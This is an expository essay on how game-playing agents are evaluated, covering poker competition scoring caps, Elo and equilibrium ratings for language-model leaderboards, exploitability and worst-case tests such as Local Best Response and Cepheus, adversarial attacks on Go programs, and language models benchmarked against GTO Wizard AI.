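By 2012 total bankroll no longer served its purpose in two-player limit hold'em. Marv Andersen's Calamari had led the 2011 field with an average of 276 mBB/h, but Slumbot won in 2012 with only 29 mBB/h, and averages had shrunk for nearly everyone. Bard suggests that either the programs were now too close to equilibrium to exploit, or they still had weaknesses that no entrant found. The top three all used strategies computed with versions of counterfactual regret minimisation, which favours the first explanation. Alberta's entry that year adapted to its opponents and came fourth, and its developers suspected that their plain equilibrium strategy would often have done better.

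The organisers responded with two changes for 2013. They added deliberately weak programs, which they called chumps, to the limit event to give adaptive agents something to exploit. In the total bankroll events, they capped an agent's winnings and losses against any single opponent at 750 mBB/h, because an agent that always folds loses at that rate.

The cap addressed what Bard calls kingmakers, agents so weak that whoever beats them by the most wins the whole event. Kingmakers were often faulty programs, and he writes that they effectively decided several total bankroll events. In no-limit hold'em a player can lose 200 big blinds in a single hand, so results against one broken entrant can outweigh results against all the others. HITSZ_CS_13, a program from the 2013 event, lost almost 20 big blinds per hand to another program, liacc. This would have moved liacc up the table if it hadn't lost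 heavily to other entrants.

Bard recalculated the 2013 no-limit ranking without the cap. The top six programs stayed in the top six, but their order changed almost completely:

| Program | Capped average, mBB/h | Capped place | Uncapped average, mBB/h | Uncapped place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slumbot | 312 | 1 | 475 | 5 |
| Hyperborean | 297 | 2 | 1,474 | 1 |
| Tartanian6 | 281 | 3 | 476 | 4 |
| Nyx | 247 | 4 | 412 | 6 |
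| Koypetition | 237 | 5 | 528 | 3 |
| Neo Poker Lab | 165 | 6 | 750 | 2 |

Against HITSZ_CS_13, Hyperborean won 8,927 mBB/h and Slumbot won 656. The cap of 750 reduced that difference to 94. A cap of 796 would have brought the two programs level overall, and at about 900 Hyperborean would have won by a statistically significant margin. The organisers had a sensible reason for choosing 750, but a higher cap would have changed the result without any change in the programs' poker skill.

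Bard concludes that the cap favoured equilibrium programs and discouraged entrants from winning as much as they could. His team had built an aggressive strategy that earned much more in tests, but submitted a more cautious one, partly because the extra winnings would not have counted. Bard has a stake in this conclusion, since Hyperborean was his team's program and would have won without the cap. His figures also support the organisers. Two of Hyperborean's twelve opponents, HITSZ_CS_13 and liacc, supplied 83 per cent of its uncapped winnings, which is the problem the cap was meant to solve.

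The cap mattered even more a year later, in 2014. Tartanian7 won the capped event and Hyperborean came seventh, but without the cap Hyperborean would have come first and Tartanian7 fourth. The two scoring rules therefore agreed that year only because of the cap. The cap also left adaptive agents little to gain, since each of the top six programs took at least 90 per cent of the capped winnings available from the four weakest entrants. Bard calculates that Alberta would have done better by submitting its run-off program to the bankroll event.

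Adding the chumps did not clearly work either. The organisers wanted the limit event to encourage agents that adapt during a match, but the 2014 winner, Escabeche, played a fixed strategy, using a neural network that Andersen had trained to imitate earlier winners. Bard finds this "unsatisfying", and reports that the organisers discontinued the event because they had no clear idea how to redesign it.

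### Elo ratings and near-copies

Many rankings of language models use Elo, a rating system designed for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers gives a predicted chance of winning. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) states the formula: if player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, then i should beat j with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)).

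Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 50 per cent, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91 per cent. In the traditional version of Elo, ratings change after every game. The new rating is the old one plus K(S − p), where S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, p is the player's expected score, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, a player rated 1,600 who beats one rated 1,500 gains about 11.5 points, because the player's expected score was already 64 per cent. Losing the same game would lower the player's rating by about 20.5 points. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. When all the results are already in, evaluators can instead fit all the ratings at once to best match the results.

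The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 1,600 has no meaning apart from the pool that produced it. Elo also reduces each player's record to one number, so it cannot represent a circle like the one among BluffBot, Monash BPP and Teddy.

Copies of a player make the problem worse. If one player always shows rock, one paper and one scissors, each wins once and loses once, so Elo rates them equally. Adding a second player who always shows rock gives paper a second win and scissors a second loss, while the two rock players tie. Fitting Elo to these results puts paper about 92 points above the rock players and scissors 92 points below them. The formula then gives paper a 74 per cent chance of beating scissors, although paper always loses that match.

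This kind of distortion can occur without a circle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which A beats B and B beats C, and copies of B distort Elo's prediction for A against C. With enough copies, games involving B dominate the data, so the fitted ratings can be wrong about A against C with little effect on the overall fit. Language-model leaderboards are vulnerable to this because developers release several versions of a model, many of them similar in strength.

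### Rating models at an equilibrium

One remedy is to stop giving every entrant the same weight. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes an earlier method called Nash averaging, which treats the choice of entrant as a game. Two imaginary players each pick an entrant to play for them, and each wants to pick the winner. The method finds a Nash equilibrium of this game and rates each entrant by how it would do against the equilibrium choice.

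In the 2006 poker table, Hyperborean beats every other program, so both players always pick it at equilibrium. Its rating is zero, and each other program's rating is its result against Hyperborean: −0.05 for BluffBot, −0.41 for Teddy and −0.72 for Monash BPP. Removing Monash BPP or adding copies of Teddy changes none of these numbers. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the equilibrium still gives rock a third of the weight, split between its two copies, so all the ratings are zero. The drawback of this stability is that the poker ratings leave out half of the evidence, the three matches in which Hyperborean did not play.

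Nash averaging was designed for two players whose gains and losses cancel. A chatbot leaderboard compares two models on a prompt, and *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game with three players. A "king" picks one model, a "rebel" picks another to challenge it, and a third player picks the prompt. The king scores between −1 and +1 depending on which model's answer a judge prefers. The rebel gets the opposite score, except that it always gets −1 for picking the king's model. The prompt player scores more when the judge's preference is stronger in either direction, so it looks for prompts that separate the two models.

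A model's rating is the change in the king's expected score if the king switched to that model while the other players kept their equilibrium strategies. A model with a very negative rating would therefore do badly against strong challengers on prompts that distinguish strong models. A model can no longer climb the ranking by beating many weak rivals or by doing well on a question that appears many times.

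Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added increasing numbers of copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself did badly. With 250 copies added, its Elo ranking had dropped sharply, but it stayed first under the equilibrium ratings even with 500. Since Gemini was judging its own answers, the test is poor evidence that it deserved first place, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results that way. The finding about copies is more secure, because the same judge supplied the preferences for both ratings. However, the test only copied prompts, so the case that equilibrium ratings also withstand copied models rests on the mathematics.

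A simulation in the same paper suggests how a rating might affect the models developers build. The simulated developers kept adding whichever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills most common among the initial prompts, while under the equilibrium rating they continued to improve across different skills. The simulated skills were independent of one another and the developers cared only about the leaderboard, so the simulation shows that such an incentive is possible but gives little evidence of how strong it is in practice.

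Kaggle Game Arena already uses both kinds of rating. When Kelly announced its Werewolf benchmark in February 2026, the Werewolf leaderboard ranked models by an "Equilibrium Rating", while the chess leaderboard used Elo. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on both. An average win rate would be hard to interpret in Werewolf, because a model's result depends on its teammates as well as its opponents, and it has to play as both villager and werewolf. The Werewolf rating shares its name with the method of Liu and colleagues, and Ian Gemp worked on both that method and Game Arena, but this does not establish that Kaggle uses the same calculation. Kelly's announcement leaves the technical details to Kaggle's blog.

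Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that head-to-head play prevents saturation because the opponents get stronger as models improve. It does remove the fixed maximum score, but the 2012 limit poker event suggests that it may not prevent saturation. Its entrants also played head to head, and their average winnings shrank to about a tenth of the previous year's, probably because so many of them had come close to the same equilibrium. Poker researchers had an algorithm for approaching equilibrium, so language models playing Werewolf may not converge in the same way. If they do, a different rating formula will not restore the differences between their scores.

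Equilibrium ratings are also less clear than averages, which anyone can check. Few readers can check an equilibrium, and a game with three players may have many of them. Liu and colleagues give the example of traffic, where driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition gives an evaluator no way to choose between them. An organiser who could choose freely among equilibria might therefore be able to decide which player wins.

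Liu and colleagues respond by fixing the choice of equilibrium in advance. Their procedure starts with every player choosing almost at random, then gradually reduces the randomness and follows the path to an equilibrium. Except in rare games, this leads to a single equilibrium. Copies can also distort the starting point. With one prompt of type A and four copies of a prompt of type B, choosing at random puts 80 per cent of the weight on B. Liu and colleagues therefore use a measure of randomness that counts prompts with the same effect on the scores as one, which restores an even split. When they used the ordinary measure instead, the rankings again changed as they added copies.

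Liu and colleagues also compared their chosen equilibrium with 128 others in the same game and found that it was "risk-dominant", roughly the safest choice for a player unsure which equilibrium the others will follow. Without added copies, their chosen equilibrium ranked the models much as Elo did, with a few models moving one or two places. To make a rating easier to interpret, they can break it down into contributions from each opponent. The three highest-ranked models gained the most from comparisons with models in their own family. Liu and colleagues speculate that developers choose to release models that compare well with their own earlier or smaller ones.

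This answers the objection that the ratings are arbitrary better than the objection that they are obscure. The breakdown is useful to a specialist, but a small set of prompts still has a large influence on the ratings, and finding out which ones requires solving the game. The ratings also depend on the type of equilibrium. When Liu and colleagues calculated them from a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on a shared signal, three models tied for first place, while the Nash version separated them. The method in *Deviation Ratings* does not require selecting an equilibrium.

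## Worst-case tests and what the poker rankings missed

All the scoring rules described so far, including equilibrium ratings, are based on matches among the agents that entered, so a weakness that no entrant exploits does not affect the scores. In a worst-case test, researchers find or train an opponent to beat the agent being tested and measure how much that opponent wins.

Write σ for the agent's strategy, b(σ) for the best response to it, and u(σ, b(σ)) for the agent's average winnings when the two meet. Let v be the value of the game, the average that equilibrium play guarantees. Then

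exploitability(σ) = v − u(σ, b(σ)).

The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero. A player who always shows rock loses every round to an opponent who always shows paper, so u = −1 and the exploitability is 0 − (−1) = 1 point per round, the worst possible. The same strategy averages zero against an equilibrium player, so even a very long match between the two would not reveal the weakness.

In poker, the value of the game depends on the seat because the dealer has an advantage. The value is zero over a pair of hands in which the players swap seats, so an agent's exploitability is the average amount that the best response to it wins across both seats. Researchers can therefore measure how far a strategy falls short of equilibrium without knowing an equilibrium. They only have to find the best response, which takes far less computation than solving the game.

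### The tree of public states

Calculating exploitability still took too much computation for the first five years of the poker competition. Two-player limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and a computer examining three billion per second would need about ten years to visit them all. Nobody knew the exploitability of any serious entrant until 2011, when Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the calculation to about a day.

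Programs usually compute a best response by working backwards from the end of the hand. At each possible ending, the program weights the result by how likely the opponent was to play that way with each set of cards it might hold. At each earlier point where the opponent acts or a card is dealt, the program adds up the values of the branches. Where the best responder acts, the program keeps the action with the highest value.

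Much of this work is repetitive because the usual method looks up the opponent's strategy again for each hand the best responder could hold, even though the opponent cannot see that hand and so plays the same way whatever it is. Johanson and colleagues instead walked a tree of public states, which contains only the bets and shared cards that a spectator would see. At each public state, their program looks up the opponent's action probabilities once and carries a list of values, one for each of up to 1,326 two-card hands the best responder could hold. They estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

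They also saved time at the showdown by sorting the hands by strength. Comparing every hand with every other takes about n² steps for n hands. Once the hands are sorted, the program needs only the total probability that the opponent holds something weaker, equal or stronger, plus a correction for hands that would use the same card twice. This was 7.7 times faster. Treating equivalent suits as one made the tree 21.5 times smaller. They split the remaining work into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which 72 processors could finish in just over a day. With all these shortcuts, the answer is still exact apart from rounding.

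### Exploitability of the 2010 and 2012 entrants

Johanson and colleagues worked with the programs' developers to measure the exploitability of seven entrants from the 2010 limit event. For comparison, always folding is exploitable for 750 mBB/h, always calling for 1,163 and always raising for 3,698.

| Agent (2010) | Exploitability, mBB/h | Result against Rockhopper, mBB/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean, run-off entry | 135 | −3 ± 2 |
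| Hyperborean, bankroll entry | 141 | −1 ± 4 |
| GGValuta | 237 | −7 ± 2 |
| Rockhopper | 300 | |
| GS6 | 318 | −37 ± 6 |
| PULPO | 399 | −9 ± 2 |
| Littlerock | 422 | −77 ± 5 |

Rockhopper won the instant run-off that year and PULPO won the total bankroll event, but they ranked fourth and sixth of the seven programs by exploitability. Four programs lost to Rockhopper by less than 10 mBB/h, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mBB/h, which nobody could have predicted from the match results.

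PULPO never mixed its actions, which made it more exploitable but helped it against weak opponents. This suited the bankroll event, which rewards winnings. Rockhopper's result is more awkward for the organisers, because they used the run-off to encourage equilibrium play. Rockhopper narrowly beat a Hyperborean entry that was less than half as exploitable.

The two measures can also agree. Johanson (2016) followed up on the 2012 event in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* and found that Slumbot, which had won under both scoring rules, was also the least exploitable of four programs, at 91 mBB/h. Hyperborean followed at 106, ZBot at 249 and Littlerock at 324. Both samples include only programs whose developers agreed to take part, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the field.

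### From exploitability to Cepheus

An absolute measure of exploitability let the University of Alberta's researchers test assumptions that had guided their work for years. One was that solving larger and more detailed simplified games would produce safer strategies in real poker, although more detail had sometimes made a strategy worse in a toy game. In limit hold'em, exploitability did fall steadily as the simplified games grew.

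When Johanson and colleagues ran counterfactual regret minimisation for longer, the strategy kept improving in the simplified game, but its exploitability in the real game fell at first and then slowly rose. The strategy was overfitting to the simplified game.

The Alberta group responded with an algorithm called CFR-BR, which searches a simplified game for the strategy that is least exploitable in the full game. Using the simplified game from their 2011 entry, it cut exploitability from about 104 mBB/h to 37. In 2012 they tried a much larger simplified game, which needed about two terabytes of memory, and reached 26.6. Johanson writes that this convinced them that their way of grouping hands would not get them to their target of 1 mBB/h. They gave up the simplification and solved the full game.

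The result was Cepheus, which Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe in *Heads-Up Limit Hold’em Poker Is Solved*, an extended account of their 2015 announcement. They ran a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation on 4,800 processor cores for 68.5 days. Cepheus had an exploitability of 0.986 mBB/h.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a person could not tell Cepheus from a perfect player in a lifetime. Suppose someone plays the best response to Cepheus without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That is 200 × 12 × 365 × 70 = 61.3 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the standard error after a lifetime is 5/√61,300,000 big blinds, or 0.64 mBB/h. A result falls at least 1.64 standard errors below its expected value one time in twenty, and 1.64 × 0.64 is about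 1.05, so they set the threshold at 1 mBB/h. The best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 mBB/h on average. After 70 years, this player would expect to be about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but would still have roughly a 6 per cent chance of being behind.

They then played Alberta's older programs against Cepheus for a million duplicate pairs of hands each. The table compares what each program lost to this nearly perfect player with what it would lose to the best response to its strategy.

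| Program | Exploitability, mBB/h | Loss to Cepheus, mBB/h |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 program's developers solved the game in separate fragments and joined them, which allowed more detail but gave up any guarantee about the worst case. The program did slightly better against Cepheus than the 2008 version but was far more exploitable. Anyone measuring progress by results against Cepheus would have missed this and recorded another year of improvement. The same limitation applies to tests against any near-equilibrium opponent, including the poker program that Provost and colleagues now use to test language models.

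The losses in the table were small enough to be hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 hands would have had a margin of error of 31 mBB/h, which is larger than any of those losses.

### Local Best Response, step by step

No-limit hold'em is far too large for the public-tree calculation. Lisý and Bowling therefore wrote an opponent that does not try to find the best response, only a good enough one. Their method, Local Best Response (LBR), has full access to the tested program's action probabilities and plays ordinary hands against it:

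1. At the start of a hand, LBR treats every pair of private cards that the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each action by the opponent, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the opponent would have taken that action with it, and rescales the results to add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the exact probabilities.
3. When it is LBR's turn, it works out its chance of winning against those hands by dealing out all the possible remaining shared cards.
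4. It then estimates the value of calling and of several raises, on the assumption that nobody will bet again afterwards, and takes the best. If nothing is worth more than zero, it folds.

Let w be the chance of winning, P the size of the pot and c the cost of calling. Calling is then worth wP − (1 − w)c. For a raise of a further r chips, LBR also works out the chance f that the opponent will fold, and the new chance of winning w′ against the hands that would not fold. The raise is worth

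fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + r) − (1 − w′)(c + r)].

Suppose LBR must pay 10 chips to call into a pot of 20. Its hand beats the opponent's weak hands, which are a quarter of the likely hands, and loses to the rest. Calling is worth ¼ × 20 − ¾ × 10 = −2.5 chips. If the opponent would fold all its weak hands and half its strong ones to a raise of 10 more, then f is ⅝, w′ is zero, and raising is worth ⅝ × 20 − ⅜ × 20 = +5 chips. LBR therefore raises, even though it probably has the worse hand, because the opponent folds too often.

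Because LBR plays legal poker, it cannot win more on average than the true best response, so its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability, within the statistical error of the match. How close the bound is to the true value depends on LBR's assumptions about later play, which are crude. Against a player who always calls, the true best response waits for all five shared cards and goes all in whenever it is more likely to win than lose. It does so on half the hands and wins three quarters of them, which earns ½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34, because it went all in as soon as it was the favourite. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call through the first two betting rounds, it won 49.

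### LBR's results for the no-limit programs

Lisý and Bowling tried several sets of bet sizes, and the table gives the most that LBR won from each program. For comparison, the margins among the top three programs in 2016 were under 24 mBB/h.

| Program | Lower bound on exploitability, mBB/h |
|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 5,062 ± 152 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 4,789 ± 156 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 4,020 ± 115 |
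| Act1 2016 | 3,302 ± 122 |
| Always fold | 750 |

Even at the low end of the error range, Act1 was exploitable for 3,180 mBB/h, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. LBR won less from Act1 than from Slumbot, yet Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition. The LBR results don't prove that Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, since a better search might have won more against either.

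The experiments also showed that the programs' weaknesses came mainly from grouping different hands together and playing them alike, rather than from unfamiliar bet sizes. Against Slumbot, LBR made most of its winnings using only four options: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or go all in. The programs' own simplified games almost always included these bets.

Lisý and Bowling checked this with a program that grouped no hands but knew only those four options. LBR, limited to the same options, lost 536 mBB/h to it, although an exact best response with those options would have won 90. That test revealed none of the program's weaknesses. When LBR could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mBB/h, because the program avoided errors from grouping hands but made errors against bets it didn't know.

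A failed attack is therefore ambiguous. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested their no-limit program of the same name against LBR, which lost by over 350 mBB/h. They concluded that either DeepStack was much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its weaknesses would take a deeper search.

### Training an opponent to find the weakness

LBR depends on poker-specific rules of thumb. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues replaced them with learning in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). If one player's strategy never changes, the other faces an ordinary learning problem. Their exploiter combines a neural network with tree search and uses the opponent's strategy during the search.

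Neither method was better against every opponent. Against a hold'em player that chose actions at random, the learned exploiter found 99 per cent of the known exploitability and LBR found 65 per cent. Against one that always called, the learned exploiter found 69 per cent and LBR found 99 per cent, as expected, because LBR assumes its opponent will call.

Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They therefore suggest measuring how much training an exploiter needs as well as how much it wins. In their own chess results, for example, the exploiter could beat an early version of their AlphaZero program, which learns by playing against itself. It never won a game against later versions, so it had no wins to learn from.

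Their exploiter beat the program at Go, where players surround territory with stones, but partly through a technicality. Human players would have removed the dead stones at the end and counted many of its wins as losses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a more serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent they trained lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the opponent took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

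The exploiter that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. This is another rock-paper-scissors cycle. Before this result, researchers had some reason to think such cycles would disappear at high levels of play.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The improved program reliably beat the original exploiter, but a newly trained exploiter won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version searching 65,536 positions per move. Another exploiter used an entirely different trick to win 91 per cent of games against a slightly older version searching less deeply. The second defence, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, produced a program that lost 81 per cent of games to a new exploiter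 trained with under 5 per cent of the compute used to train the defender. The third, switching to a different type of neural network, did not remove the weakness either.

If a worst-case test becomes a standing benchmark, developers who know the attack can train against it. A perfect score then shows only that the program has learned to counter that attack, so testers have to retrain the exploiter for each program.

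### Exact tests in smaller games

Training an exploiter is also slow. In the toy poker game Leduc hold'em, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to approximate a best response that an exact calculation finds in 30 millionths of a second. They recommend the exact calculation wherever it is feasible.

Exact worst-case testing is feasible in more games than it used to be. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that calculates exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of decision points, including a version of Liar's Dice. They used it to compare learning algorithms across 7,000 training runs. Several methods designed for games with hidden information did no better than simpler general-purpose ones, which researchers had mostly treated as weak baselines.

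Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers had tuned the simple methods badly, partly because they relied on head-to-head results, in which A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. If so, the lack of an absolute measure affected which algorithms people worked on as well as how they ranked finished programs. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of exact test to algorithms that language models helped to discover, because an agent can score well against fixed baselines merely by exploiting their flaws.

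### Access, cost and rare opponents

*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that researchers traditionally define exploitability only for two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Researchers can still train an exploiter in a game with more players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does so for Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training one player against two unchanging copies of it. The exploiter's average reward fell from about 1 unit per round against an early version of Solly to about 0.25 against later ones. This is good evidence that Solly improved, but the test doesn't cover two opponents who coordinate against it.

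Access to the agent's strategy is a bigger obstacle for current systems. To run LBR, researchers need to know what the agent would do with every possible hand, not just the one it holds. If LBR considers only one bet size, this can take up to 1,327 times as much computation as an ordinary match. Provost and colleagues paid $1,915 for GPT-5.4 to play 5,000 hands, so running LBR on the same number of hands could cost about $2.5 million. That excludes the repeated queries needed to estimate how often the model would choose each action. A learned exploiter avoids some of these queries but may need a very large number of practice games.

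Human testers are a cheaper addition. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that tested fighting-game programs against both trained exploiters and people. The programs showed some robustness, but people could beat them fairly consistently with a defensive posture and well-timed low kicks.

The remaining objection to worst-case tests is that a worst-case opponent may never turn up. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone without a copy of the full strategy could win even 135 mBB/h from the best 2010 program. Polaris, an Alberta program, was exploitable for 235 mBB/h, nearly five times what a professional hopes to win from a weaker player, but the professionals who played it in 2008 did not find a way to win at that rate and narrowly lost. The contest rankings were probably better than worst-case tests for predicting the next match between known opponents.

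That reassurance holds only while the weakness stays hidden. Wang and colleagues needed a great deal of computing power to find the ring attack, but human experts then learned it from the game records and beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. Online players later found new versions, and KataGo's developer had to add them to the training positions by hand.

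## The end of the poker competition and the use of old winners as fixed opponents

Researchers have to retrain an exploiter for every new program, and the meaning of a yearly ranking changes with the entrants. A fixed opponent, an agent that stays the same for years, avoids both problems and lets researchers compare results from different years. Slumbot, the last champion of the poker competition, is one such opponent, and anyone has been able to play it through a public interface since 2021.

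### Changes to the events

As programs improved, the organisers added harder games. AAAI introduced the multiplayer event in 2008 because the most successful methods for two-player games did not apply to it, and expected it to spur new techniques. By 2012, according to IEEE Spectrum, the contest had three games: two-player limit, two-player no-limit and three-player limit. Each had two scoring rules, making six titles in all.

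The 2014 ACPC results include a fourth game, three-player Kuhn poker, in which each player gets a single card. The game is small enough that a program can easily store a complete strategy, but Waugh called it "unsolvable" when the organisers ran it on its own in 2015, because no strategy guarantees a result against two other players. Two-player limit hold'em was hard because of its size, so researchers eventually solved it with enough computing power, but more computing power would not remove the difficulty of a third player.

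Some participants wanted larger games too. The Annual Computer Poker Competition's mailing list has a January 2015 thread about new events and a March 2015 proposal for six-player no-limit hold'em. But in the call for the 2016 contest, the organisers committed only to two-player no-limit and three-player Kuhn poker. Waugh wrote that the two limit events would go ahead if enough teams were interested, and that the organisers expected to change or replace them in later years.

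### Disk space and thinking time

The organisers ran the submitted programs themselves, so they had to limit the computing resources each could use. Time was already a problem in 2006, when the Computer Poker Research Group warned that the special slow event for Carnegie Mellon's program might not be repeated. The limits favoured programs that did most of their computing in advance. A team could use a supercomputer beforehand, as long as the finished strategy fitted on the contest's disk and the program could look up its moves quickly.

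Baby Tartanian8 won the 2016 competition, which had ten teams by Carnegie Mellon University's count. Spice and Froelich report in *Carnegie Mellon “Baby Tartanian8” Pokerbot Sweeps Annual Competition* that the original Tartanian8 strategy was computed on Comet, a supercomputer in San Diego. Brown and Sandholm entered a version compressed by purification, which stored one action wherever the full strategy mixed several.

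A program loses almost nothing by being this predictable against an opponent that plays close to equilibrium and does not adapt. The disk limit therefore encouraged a weakness that could barely show up in the ranking.

### DeepStack and Libratus

In 2017, two programs reached expert and superhuman levels of no-limit play outside the contest. Moravčík and colleagues' DeepStack beat professional players by 492 mBB/h over 44,000 hands. It soundly beat ten of the eleven professionals who each played 3,000 hands, according to Card Player's *Another Poker AI Beats Humans At No-Limit Hold'em*. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus beat four specialists in the two-player game by 147 mBB/h over 120,000 hands.

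Provost and colleagues estimate that a strong professional wins about 5 bb/100, or 50 mBB/h, so both margins are large. DeepStack's larger margin is not evidence that it was the better program, because the two programs faced different opponents.

The leading programs of 2016 looked up their moves in a strategy computed before the match. DeepStack works out a new strategy every time it has to act:

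1. It keeps track of how likely it would be to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and of how much each hand the opponent might hold is worth.
2. It solves a small game that covers only the next few actions, with a neural network estimating the value of whatever comes later.
3. It picks an action at random, using the probabilities in the solution, and then discards the solution.

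DeepStack calculates each move in under five seconds on a single graphics card. To train its main networks, Moravčík and colleagues had solved 11 million randomly generated poker situations in advance. Because DeepStack always starts from the actual cards and bets, it doesn't treat different hands as identical or an unfamiliar bet as a familiar one. Those two shortcuts caused the weaknesses that LBR had revealed in contest programs.

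A program like this needs little disk space but a lot of computing for each move. Libratus needed far more computing overall, over 15 million core-hours according to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026). Waugh and Bard, who had both chaired the contest, worked on DeepStack, and Brown and Sandholm, who built Libratus, had won its 2016 no-limit event. The contest stopped reflecting the state of the art partly because its leading participants had moved on to methods poorly suited to its rules.

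### Why the contest stopped

Judging by thread titles, nobody announced the end of the contest on its mailing list. The last thread, from December 2018, is about a bug in a hand history. The list is not a complete record, though, because it also has no call for entries for 2018, when a contest did take place.

The organisers' messages suggest that they were short of money and time. They had planned the 2017 contest for January, and in March a participant asked for the results. Waugh announced the no-limit results on 2 November, took sole responsibility for the delay, and wrote that staying within the budget had required a "non-trivial amount of work". Because of the budget, he also could not say when the benchmark server, where competitors could run matches in 2014, would be available.

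Provost and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2026. They wrote that the strict computing limits no longer suited programs that reason during play, and that the contest ended around the time the first superhuman no-limit programs appeared.

The two explanations are compatible, since programs that compute at every move are more expensive to run. Neither is conclusive. Waugh was writing about 2017, and one more edition followed, so the tight budget did not end the contest at once. Provost and colleagues were looking back after eight years while introducing a replacement. Saturation is a less likely reason, at least in no-limit hold'em, because the 2016 programs still had enormous weaknesses and DeepStack had just shown that a program could play much better.

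### Slumbot after the contest

Eric Jackson opened Slumbot to other programs through a public interface in 2021. Researchers still use it. In a thesis at NYU Shanghai, Li (2026) tested a new agent that switches between safe play and exploiting its opponent. The agent did not beat Slumbot.

The interface lacks a strong method for reducing luck, so researchers need many hands, and some play far too few. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) gave each of nine language models 100 hands against Slumbot. Qwen3-4B, a small model, finished more than one big blind per hand (100 bb/100) above GPT-5, which would be an extraordinary gap over a full match. But the standard deviation is about 13 big blinds per hand, so each model's average has a standard error of 1.3 big blinds after 100 hands, and the gap could easily be luck.

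Winnings against a fixed opponent with large weaknesses can also rank a weak program above a strong one. LBR, given full access to Slumbot's strategy, won about 400 bb/100 against the 2016 version. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates equilibrium play, beat Slumbot by 19.4 ± 4.1 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. LBR would look about twenty times as good by this measure, even though it is a simple program that lost heavily to DeepStack. Provost and colleagues, who work for GTO Wizard, also consider Slumbot too exploitable to be a rigorous benchmark, and their company offers its own program as the replacement.

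### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) to GTO Wizard AI in tests that Li and colleagues ran in April and May 2026. This was the smallest loss in their comparison for a language model without added poker advice. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0 bb/100, also without advice. When they gave GPT-5.5 a set of expert rules, its loss fell to 5.7 bb/100.

Provost and colleagues released the benchmark in March 2026. It uses the old contest's rules for two-player no-limit hold'em, with blinds of 50 and 100 chips and a fresh stack of 20,000 for every hand. Each model played 5,000 hands. At each decision, it received a text description of its cards, the shared cards and the betting so far, and had to choose a legal action and give a short reason. It had no calculator or other tools. The 14 models in their cost table took 1,930 hours to play and cost $5,208 in total.

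The error margin for each result in the table is one standard error. The figures come from the more detailed table by Provost and colleagues, because their summary table uses one standard error for some agents and about two for others.

| Agent | Result against GTO Wizard AI, bb/100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 ± 2.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Expert rules, no language model | −13.2 ± 1.9 | Li and colleagues |
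| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | Li and colleagues |
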